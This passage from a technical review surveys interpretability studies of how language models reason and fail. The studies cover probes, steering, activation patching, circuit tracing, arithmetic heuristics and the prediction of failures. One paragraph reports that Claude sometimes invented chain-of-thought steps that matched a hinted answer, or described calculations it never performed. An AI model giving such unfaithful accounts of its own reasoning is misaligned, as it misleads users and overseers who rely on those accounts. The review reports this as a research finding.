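
CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern, so that problems close together in one are close together in the other. It is 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The models' hidden states can have different lengths.

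Average similarity was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least 10 solved. The two largest models showed nearly the same difference (0.901 and 0.839). The result varied a great deal by subject:

| Problems | Similarity on hard problems minus similarity on easy ones |
|---|---|
| All 800 | +0.067 |
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
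| Everyday common sense | +0.007 |
| Grade-school mathematics | −0.122 |

The effect is present in only two subjects. In mathematics, similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas a science question allows several routes to the answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it. They also suggest that hard problems make models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, which would make their hidden states more alike, but the only evidence for this is a correlation.

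Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Usama and Chang conclude that models read problems in similar ways but produce answers differently. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results, an average similarity of 0.917 in the deep layers.

A baseline in the same paper gives reason to doubt that these figures measure understanding. Untrained models with random parameters had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models on the same 800 problems. Networks that have learned nothing can therefore be very similar, presumably because they share the transformer design and receive the same text. High similarity on hard problems doesn't show that the models had learned the same representation, let alone a correct one.

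Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, about three points better than always predicting the more common outcome (62.9%). Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 55%. Even the three-point gain might come from the probe detecting a question's subject, since models may do better on some of the four tests than on others.

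In an ablation, the experimenters then removed from the hidden states the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. On problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such problems, so across 14 models this is about one answer in 70. On problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed on average, and between 3% and 7% in each of the eight models tested. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that the models share information relevant to the task but barely use it.

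A direction for "this answer will be correct" represents the model's likely success, not the problem itself, so that conclusion does not follow. A pupil who works out 7 × 8 from the 7 and the 8 would still get 56 without feeling sure of the answer. Similarly, a model could lose all information about its likely success and still use its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother. Researchers could test whether it uses that representation by changing the singer in the hidden states, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "Texas" with "California".

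### Readable before usable

A similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses appears during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight checkpoints each, on four kinds of short question with a fixed answer format. At the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000, a probe could already read the target feature almost perfectly in models of every size. The models' scores for the possible answers became informative much later. In the largest model, these scores were hardly better than chance at step 1,000 and separated right answers from wrong ones well only at the end of training.

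Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden states, a method called steering, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. It moved the answers the wrong way in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one. With a threshold of two standard errors, chance would produce about two exceptions in 48, so the five exceptions need little explanation.

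The lack of effect is harder to interpret. Xun added a short vector at one place in the network, and in the largest models even the biggest effect was indistinguishable from noise. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a vector half as long as the hidden state on their task with names and assignments. When they steered Pythia-1.4B towards the answer its probe had read, they corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end.

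Part of that rise came from the probe choosing the right answer more often. When the experimenters supplied the correct answer, steering fixed 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. Steering had therefore become effective within the first 6% of training. In both Pythia studies, steering does little at the start of training, but their results differ for finished models, where the size of the edit and the choice of task probably matter.

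She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that prompting could make a different model, CrystalCoder, express anger well before steering could. Steering for anger began to work about 68% of the way through training, as the hidden states for different emotions became easier to separate with a linear rule.

Results from fully trained models are similar. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that steering works better for concepts whose hidden states are more clearly separated. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the best predictor of steering's effect was how well a concept aligned with the model's output weights. Across 24 concepts, the correlation between this alignment and the effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

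Adding a vector d to the last hidden state changes the score for "are" relative to "is" by d·(w_are − w_is), where w_are and w_is are the output weights for the two words. If d is at right angles to w_are − w_is, the relative score does not change, even if a probe can accurately identify plurals along d. If d is added in an earlier layer, the rest of the network can turn it into something that affects the output, but it may not.

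*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the hidden states of a model that judged factual statements into many separate features. The features that a probe relied on overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answers changed many more answers than removing features that mattered only to the probe. An accurate probe can therefore rely on some features that affect the answer and others that only accompany it.

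### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Probes would be especially useful if they could show where a long chain of thought goes wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. They divided each failed attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. From many of these steps, they had the model continue 8 or 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

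This gave three kinds of failure. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the beginning. In a near miss, it could still have succeeded from every point tested, so another try might have worked. In the rest, the attempt became unrecoverable at some step partway through, meaning that no more than 10% of continuations succeeded from that step or any later one.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written text, such as sentence lengths and signs of backtracking, did so 77 to 78% of the time, so most of what the probe detected could also be detected from the text.

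The probe was also least reliable on some of the most serious failures. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave better-than-even odds of being right to 81% of the attempts that had become unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of near misses. A probe trained with a different method on the same layers ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. A probe's apparent findings about a hidden state therefore depend partly on its training method.

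Probes did no better at locating the failing step. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to locate it came within two steps 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the attempt's length and always picked a point late in it. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, the one probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step.

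The labels may be too noisy to show how much. They agreed with a more thorough estimate only 64% of the time with 8 continuations per step, and 75% with 16. For about half of the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. These results are therefore evidence against the probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested, and weaker evidence against the idea that hidden states reveal where reasoning fails.

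The failing step can also come well after the first mistake. In these models, the typical attempt became unrecoverable about 70 to 75% of the way through. Zhu and colleagues looked for the first invalid step in each attempt by a smaller reasoning model and found that most were in the first 30% of the text. The models and problems differed, but both results could hold for a single attempt, because a model can make a mistake early and remain able to correct it for a long time. A probe trained to detect the mistake would then flag an earlier step than one trained to detect when recovery becomes unlikely.

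## What happens when the internals are altered

A probe may detect a representation of Stevie Wonder in a model's hidden states, but only altering those states can show whether the model uses that representation to name his mother.

### Removing and replacing parts of a network

In an ablation, the experimenter switches off one component while the model answers a question. The component may be a neuron (one unit in a feed-forward step), an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) or a single direction in the hidden states. Some experimenters set the component's output to zero. If the output is never zero in normal use, the rest of the network receives an unfamiliar input, which alone may make the answer wrong. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is safer because it removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

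Activation patching compares two prompts. For example, the "clean" prompt asks whether 1987 is greater than 1923, and the "corrupted" prompt has the numbers swapped. The experimenter records the hidden states from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one of them inserted. The usual score is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and the result is

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

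Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after patching. The recovered fraction is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching restored three quarters of the difference. Here the answer changes from "No" to "Yes" when the score rises above zero, which happens when the recovered fraction exceeds one third. A component with a fraction of 0.3 can therefore matter even if patching it alone does not change the answer.

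A patch can also change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers. The first is 1 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the answer but is 0 on both kinds of prompt. If the experimenter patches only the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two numbers, the corrupted state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes, even though this hidden state played no part in the original difference between the clean and corrupted answers.

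*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists such "interpretability illusions" among the known criticisms of these methods and notes that other researchers have answered some of the criticisms. One safeguard is to patch the whole hidden state, which in the example gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. Another is to check whether the patched state resembles any state the model produces on its own. In the example, (0, 1) does not.

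### Comparing a network with an algorithm

An interchange intervention tests whether a hidden state functions as a variable in a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network receives four items and must decide whether two comparisons agree. The algorithm first computes L (whether items 1 and 2 are the same) and R (whether items 3 and 4 are the same), then outputs "yes" if L and R are equal.

For the input "cat, cat, pen, cup", L is true and R is false, so the output is "no". For an input starting with "sun, map", L is false. If a hidden state stands for L, copying it from the second run into the first should make L false too and change the output to "yes". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The share of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested their small two-hop models in much the same way by swapping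 states for Bob.

A variable such as L rarely has its own neuron. Researchers therefore train a map that transforms the hidden state so that a few of the resulting numbers represent L. They then swap those numbers and convert the result back. Most use a linear map, which can do little more than rotate the hidden state.

Without that restriction, the test can become meaningless. Sutter and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The main condition is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so each hidden state identifies its input. An unrestricted map can then recover the input, compute L, and choose a hidden state that makes the network produce the required output. The map therefore does the calculation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Other conditions include enough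 layers for the algorithm's steps and, at every layer, some hidden state that leads to each possible output.

The problem also arises in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and the next says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random parameters. They could also match the algorithm to trained models too small to learn the task. With a linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

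The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. This is only a partial defence, since the experiments scored the maps on examples held out from training. A better defence is to use linear maps and repeat the test on a random network, much as researchers check probes against shuffled labels. However, a linear map may miss features that the network stores nonlinearly. Many experiments avoid the problem by swapping whole hidden states, which requires no trained map.

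### Tracing a two-hop question

To alter the right part of a network, researchers first have to find it, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a replacement model, which substitutes a much larger set of "features" for the neurons in the feed-forward steps. Only about a hundred features are active on each token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. An attribution graph then shows how the features influence one another on one prompt. The influence of feature s on feature t is

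aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is how strongly it feeds into t on that prompt.

These influences add together because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only about half the time. The researchers correct this for each prompt by adding back the difference between the two models. The outputs then match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by altering the features in the original model.

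*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using 30 million features. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" combining with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

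The strongest of these tests replaced "Texas" with "California", which made the model answer "Sacramento". Suppression pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal value, so it may have put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. But an accidental side effect is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted. They also inserted places that are not American states. Some of these needed a stronger push, so they may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

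The model used a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route, so whether it reasoned or used a shortcut may have no single answer, even for one question. The traces also don't show how common two-step reasoning is, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the prompts where the method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried.

Anthropic's researchers also used an intervention to cause a failure. By default, Claude declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people, but features for familiar names suppress that default. When the researchers activated those features for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The same failure can occur without an intervention when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The model then invents an answer because the default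 refusal has been wrongly suppressed.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model has learned a general method, because the methods taught in school work for every number. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. In the smaller Llama, patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last token, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

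To check that they had found the whole circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average and measured

(circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

using the score of the correct answer. The result was 0.96, so the circuit accounted for nearly all of the model's support for correct answers. Within it, only about 200 neurons per layer mattered much for each operation, roughly 1.5% of the total.

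Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules, and call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". One neuron responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others responded to properties of the numbers in the question, such as whether the first was even.

Partial rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose one group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules allow 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68. Claude's mental arithmetic works in a similar way. If one path estimates that 36 + 59 is in the nineties and another finds that the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

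Ablation confirmed that the models use these rules. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because each answer depends on several rules. When the researchers switched off up to 25 neurons per layer, drawn from all the rules that applied to a problem, Pythia's accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened at every stage of training they tested, so the rules had not replaced an earlier method.

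Llama 3 8B had more matching neurons on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer, which suggests that the model had relevant rules but they were too weak or did not respond when they should have. The comparison covered only 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and the difference was small.

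Nikankin and colleagues conclude that improving arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture. Their results do not establish this, because a model could also improve by strengthening its existing rules or writing out the calculation. The models they studied also read numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, which makes it harder to calculate column by column. Models that read each digit separately may use a different method.

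### Abstract patterns and written steps

Some tasks call for a rule that does not depend on particular words. In the sequence "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map", the next word should be "sun" because the third item repeats the first. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 3 70B handles such rules and found three kinds of attention head:

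- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, convert words into abstract symbols based on how the words relate to one another. "Cat dog cat" becomes ABA.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of symbols and predict that the next one is A.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that A stands for, which is now "sun".

The middle step works on symbols that could stand for any word, which is evidence that language models do more than match familiar words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also developed symbol abstraction heads. These transformers showed only some of the signs of the mechanism found in pretrained models, and they used a rotation to apply the rule to the new words. Different models may therefore share the first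 stage even if the later ones vary.

Patching can also show whether a written chain of thought contributes to the answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" A probe could read the value of A from Qwen2.5-7B only 18% of the time before the model began to write, but almost perfectly during the chain of thought. The researchers then replaced hidden states with those from a different problem. Replacements in the chain of thought could change the final answer, but those in the original problem did not.

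In these problems, the written steps were part of the calculation. Once the model has written "A = 1 + 5", it no longer needs the original equations, which would explain why changing the hidden states of those equations has no effect. When Llama 3.2 3B gave wrong answers, a probe often found the correct value at an earlier point in the text, so the model may have computed the value and then lost it or failed to output it.

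The result does not extend to every chain of thought. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that left no trace in its features. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. The problems in the study by Kudo and colleagues were easy enough that the models solved nearly all of them. A model may be more likely to invent steps when it cannot carry out the real ones.

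### One task in several model families

Two models can give the same answers by different mechanisms. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models which of two four-digit numbers was larger and patched their attention heads one at a time. All six were right at least 98% of the time. The table shows the recovered fraction for the two most influential heads in each:

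| Model | Layer of strongest head | Strongest head | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the hidden states for "yes" and "no" prompts were mixed together before the strongest heads and clearly separated after them. Adding a vector along the main direction of such a head's output shifted the model steadily towards one answer or the other, and often changed its answer. The prompts had begun to separate several layers before the strongest head in Gemma and two layers before it in Llama. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models produce the comparison in a few heads, while the other two families spread it over many.

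The evidence is convincing for Gemma, where no head stands out. It is weaker for Llama, where the gap between the strongest head and the next is larger than in Qwen2.5 7B. The case for Llama therefore depends on when the separation appears. The researchers looked for this separation in the two directions along which the hidden states varied most, so they could have missed an earlier signal in Qwen that lay in another direction.

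These are differences between models that succeed. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied failures in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They changed the names in grade-school problems or the format of numbers, for instance writing "$5" as "5 dollars". The models went from a right answer to a wrong one on between 29% and 45% of the problems. These figures are much higher than the drops in accuracy that Mirzadeh and colleagues found, partly because they don't count problems that went from wrong to right.

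For 60 such failures per model, they inserted hidden states from the original problem at the tokens where the two versions differed, one layer at a time. In a separate test, they switched off one attention or feed-forward step at a time. The table shows how many failures at least one of these changes corrected:

| Model | Patching | Feed-forward step off | Attention step off | Proposed type of failure |
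|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | high, count not compared here | Localised |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 27 of 60 | Distributed |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 24 of 60 | Entangled |

Llama clearly differs from the other two. The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" failures is much less certain, since it depends on whether switching off attention or feed-forward steps corrected more failures. The gaps of six and five failures are each about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced them.

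Qwen's score of zero is also puzzling. If the two versions of a problem lined up token for token, replacing every changed token in the first layer would restore the original problem and correct the answer. Since this never happened, the replacements probably covered only part of the difference or did not line up, as when "$5" becomes "5 dollars". Part of the contrast between models may therefore come from how they split text into tokens. The study also can't show that architecture is responsible, as Han and colleagues suggest it is, because it tested only one model per family.

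In Qwen, ablation corrected nearly half of the failures and patching corrected none. One reason is that ablation had many chances to succeed, because each of the 28 layers has two kinds of step to switch off. If a model is almost undecided between two answers, one of these disturbances may change its answer to the right one without removing the cause of the error. Testing random disturbances of the same size would show how often this happens.

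The two methods can also give conflicting results because a network has several ways to reach the same answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied small models that reason by feeding hidden states, called "latent thoughts", back into themselves instead of writing a chain of thought. Removing the latent thoughts from one model lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 36% to 8%. In a variant with a different training schedule, removing them raised accuracy from 31% to 39%, which would suggest that the model did not need them. But replacing them all with its latent thoughts from another problem strongly moved its output towards that problem's answer.

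The variant could evidently use its latent thoughts when they were present but didn't need them. A component may therefore be in use even if ablating it changes nothing, and a successful patch doesn't show that the model depends on the component. Aswal and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence a component has, rather than asking whether the model uses it, and comparing the result with models that lack the proposed mechanism. In their comparison, these control models also showed patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning.

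### Right answers that start out wrong

Interventions at different layers can show where in the network a model's answer forms. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked four models answering short factual questions. In the first half to two thirds of the network, moving the hidden state almost never made the answer correct. The answer then appeared at a single layer. From that layer on, questions with the same answer had similar hidden states, and moving a state to the centre of a group with a different answer changed the reply. Wrong answers formed in the same way, and in near misses the right answer ranked second.

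In other tasks, a model favours the wrong answer before it reaches the right one. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models on 278 pairs of statements that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. Suppose the pair is "The gate is open" and "The gate is not open". At each layer, the measure is

(score of "open" − score of "closed") after the first statement − the same difference after the second

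The subtraction removes any general preference for one of the two words. If the differences are 3 and −2 at the last layer, the result is 5, and the model has processed the statements correctly. If they are 1 and 2 in a middle layer, the result is −1, so at that layer the model favours "open" more after the statement that the gate is not open than after the statement that it is open. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip".

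To check that this was more than a quirk of reading the middle layers, Deng moved their hidden states into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong word. This check matters because the logit lens had greatly exaggerated the effect in Llama 3 8B, with a dip of 0.72 compared with 0.02 by the causal measure. The table shows how much larger the causal dip was in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in the pretrained models they came from:

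| Model | Change in the wrong-dip |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 |

All the models gave the right final answer at least 97% of the time, so none of this showed in their answers. Within Qwen2.5, the larger models had a bigger dip after fine-tuning, the opposite of what one would expect if size simply made internal representations more reliable. Other families did not show the same increase at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Deng compared only one size in each of them, so the results show that families differ at similar sizes, but not how size affects Llama or Mistral. The negative figure for Llama is small enough to be chance given nine comparisons, and the one for Qwen3 is not statistically significant.

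The later layers seem to correct the error. When Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. But answers changed for 11% of the third of items with the largest dips and for none of the third with the smallest. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. Compressing the late layers also did the most damage to items with large dips, while storing all the parameters at lower precision did not affect those items disproportionately.

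Ordinary fine-tuning can improve a model's answers while making its internal error worse. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it raised accuracy on new items to 100% but increased the causal dip from 0.13 to 0.36. Adding a penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers gave the same accuracy and reduced the dip to 0.04. Most of Deng's results come from a single training run and from very short statements, so they may not apply to longer reasoning.

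Some failures on longer texts came instead from the answer format. Llama 3 8B answered 54% of the pairs correctly when it had to write A or B after reading a short scenario. It got 85% right when Deng compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full wording of the two answers. The model could often tell the answers apart but could not match its choice to the right letter, which is a readout failure. Qwen2.5 7B gained only three percentage points from the same change.

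Late layers can also make a right answer wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave 11 models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. Accuracy in the early layers was about the same as with correct examples, but it fell in the later layers. Switching off the late layers improved accuracy. Late layers can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on the task and the prompt.

### A direction for reasoning and recall

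If a model works out some answers and recalls others, something in its hidden states might influence which it does. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and subtracted the average for questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. The resulting direction, r, points from recall towards reasoning.

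They strengthen this signal by steering the model along r. To remove it from a hidden state h, they compute

h − (h·r̂)r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. If h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4).

The direction separated recall questions from reasoning questions across subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along it correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. Hong and colleagues report that strengthening the signal while the models answered improved their performance on reasoning tasks. Usama and Chang found a smaller effect, with few answers changing when they removed a direction for correctness.

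The intervention shows that the direction affects performance, but not that it switches the model between memory and reasoning. Many of the reasoning questions are about mathematics, so the direction may partly represent numbers or the need to calculate. Adding it could help a model treat a question as a calculation, even if the model would not otherwise have relied on memory. A stronger test would use a question that the model can answer either from memory or by working it out, such as a familiar sum, and check which circuit becomes active when the direction changes.

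## Using the internals to predict and repair failures

If researchers have found the cause of a model's errors, they should be able to predict which new problems it will get wrong and correct some of the wrong answers. Both tests are stricter than explaining past failures, because an explanation can be fitted to a result that is already known.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is still in use

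In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Llama 3 8B's errors on tasks for which researchers had already proposed a mechanism. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed mechanism compares the price with each limit and answers "yes" if the price passes both comparisons. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the currency format, lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

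Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. For each question in the new format, they copy the part of the hidden state that should hold a comparison into several ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. The score is the share of the resulting outputs that match the mechanism's predictions. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is probably wrong. The score doesn't show why, because the copied state could be garbled, or it could hold the right comparison while the model's original answer ignored it.

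The table compares this method with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer, and with an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. Each figure is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
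|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On price questions in the original format, the ordinary probe scored 0.96, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.91. Its drop to 0.63 suggests that it had learned signs of correctness specific to that format. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed tasks.

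The method's advantage was smaller where the mechanism was less well known. It barely beat the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format. Huang and colleagues also found that some causally used representations predicted errors poorly, probably because the model forms them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. Someone also has to propose the right algorithm before the method can be used, which is much harder for an olympiad problem than for a price comparison.

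### A sign of the rule that works against it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every false string, such as "(()(", met neither condition. A model could therefore classify the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but wrong nesting, show which rule a model learned.

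All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they differed from one another on new ones. Some counted brackets, some mostly checked the nesting, and another 18, all with a single layer, used only the first bracket. That shortcut would have misjudged half of the "false" strings in training, so these models must have overridden it on familiar strings, and an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

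The researchers tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. Some models had a head that distinguished the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

However, many of these heads did not help the model check the nesting. When Li and colleagues made the most common type attend equally to all earlier tokens, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. Similarly, sweating is a good sign that someone is hot, although it cools them down. A feature can therefore predict a model's behaviour on new problems without being the right thing to change to repair it.

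The heads were also of limited use for prediction, because a formula based only on a model's size and training settings predicted the rule better (0.95 versus 0.85, on the same scale as the table above). The heads did better on settings that were not used to fit the formula, scoring 0.73 versus 0.54.

### Telling robust answers from brittle ones

Nobody has fully worked out how language models solve olympiad mathematics problems, which makes their failures harder to predict. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a public contest, each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new names. The entry must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. Accuracy on the contest's example problems dropped sharply after rewording.

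Štefánik and colleagues plan to use 150 problems for development and 30 private ones for the final test. Half are previously unpublished, which limits the role of memorised solutions. Running at least eight models on the private problems gives about 240 test cases. The organisers leave out cases without a clear label, for example when a model solves the original problem only some of the time.

Two simple methods were tested on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a balanced scale on which guessing scores 50%. A probe of the last token of the question scored 58% (±7.5 points). A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote its chain of thought scored 69% (±10.1 points). These are the best results from several types of classifier, so they may be slightly too high. The comparison also favours the uncertainty method, which can use the whole solution, while the probe uses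 only the model's state before it starts to write.

The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month. A high-scoring entry might not identify the cause of brittle answers, because the rules allow any statistic about a model, including its output probabilities. It could succeed by recognising hesitant solutions, much as text features alone nearly matched a probe in the study by Subhnil and colleagues.

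### What a repair can show

Correcting a wrong answer by changing hidden states does not by itself establish a readout failure, even though the model's parameters stay the same, because the change may supply the answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" and an experimenter inserts a hidden state from another run that was about to output "yes". This can correct the answer even if the first run contained no information in favour of "yes".

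A repair is evidence of a readout failure if the experimenter only moves or removes information that was already in the failed run, and chooses what to change without knowing the right answer. The repair adds information if the inserted state comes from a run that solved the problem. It also adds information if the experimenter tries many changes and keeps those that produce the right answer, because that selection supplies what the model lacked.

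### Directions chosen with the answer

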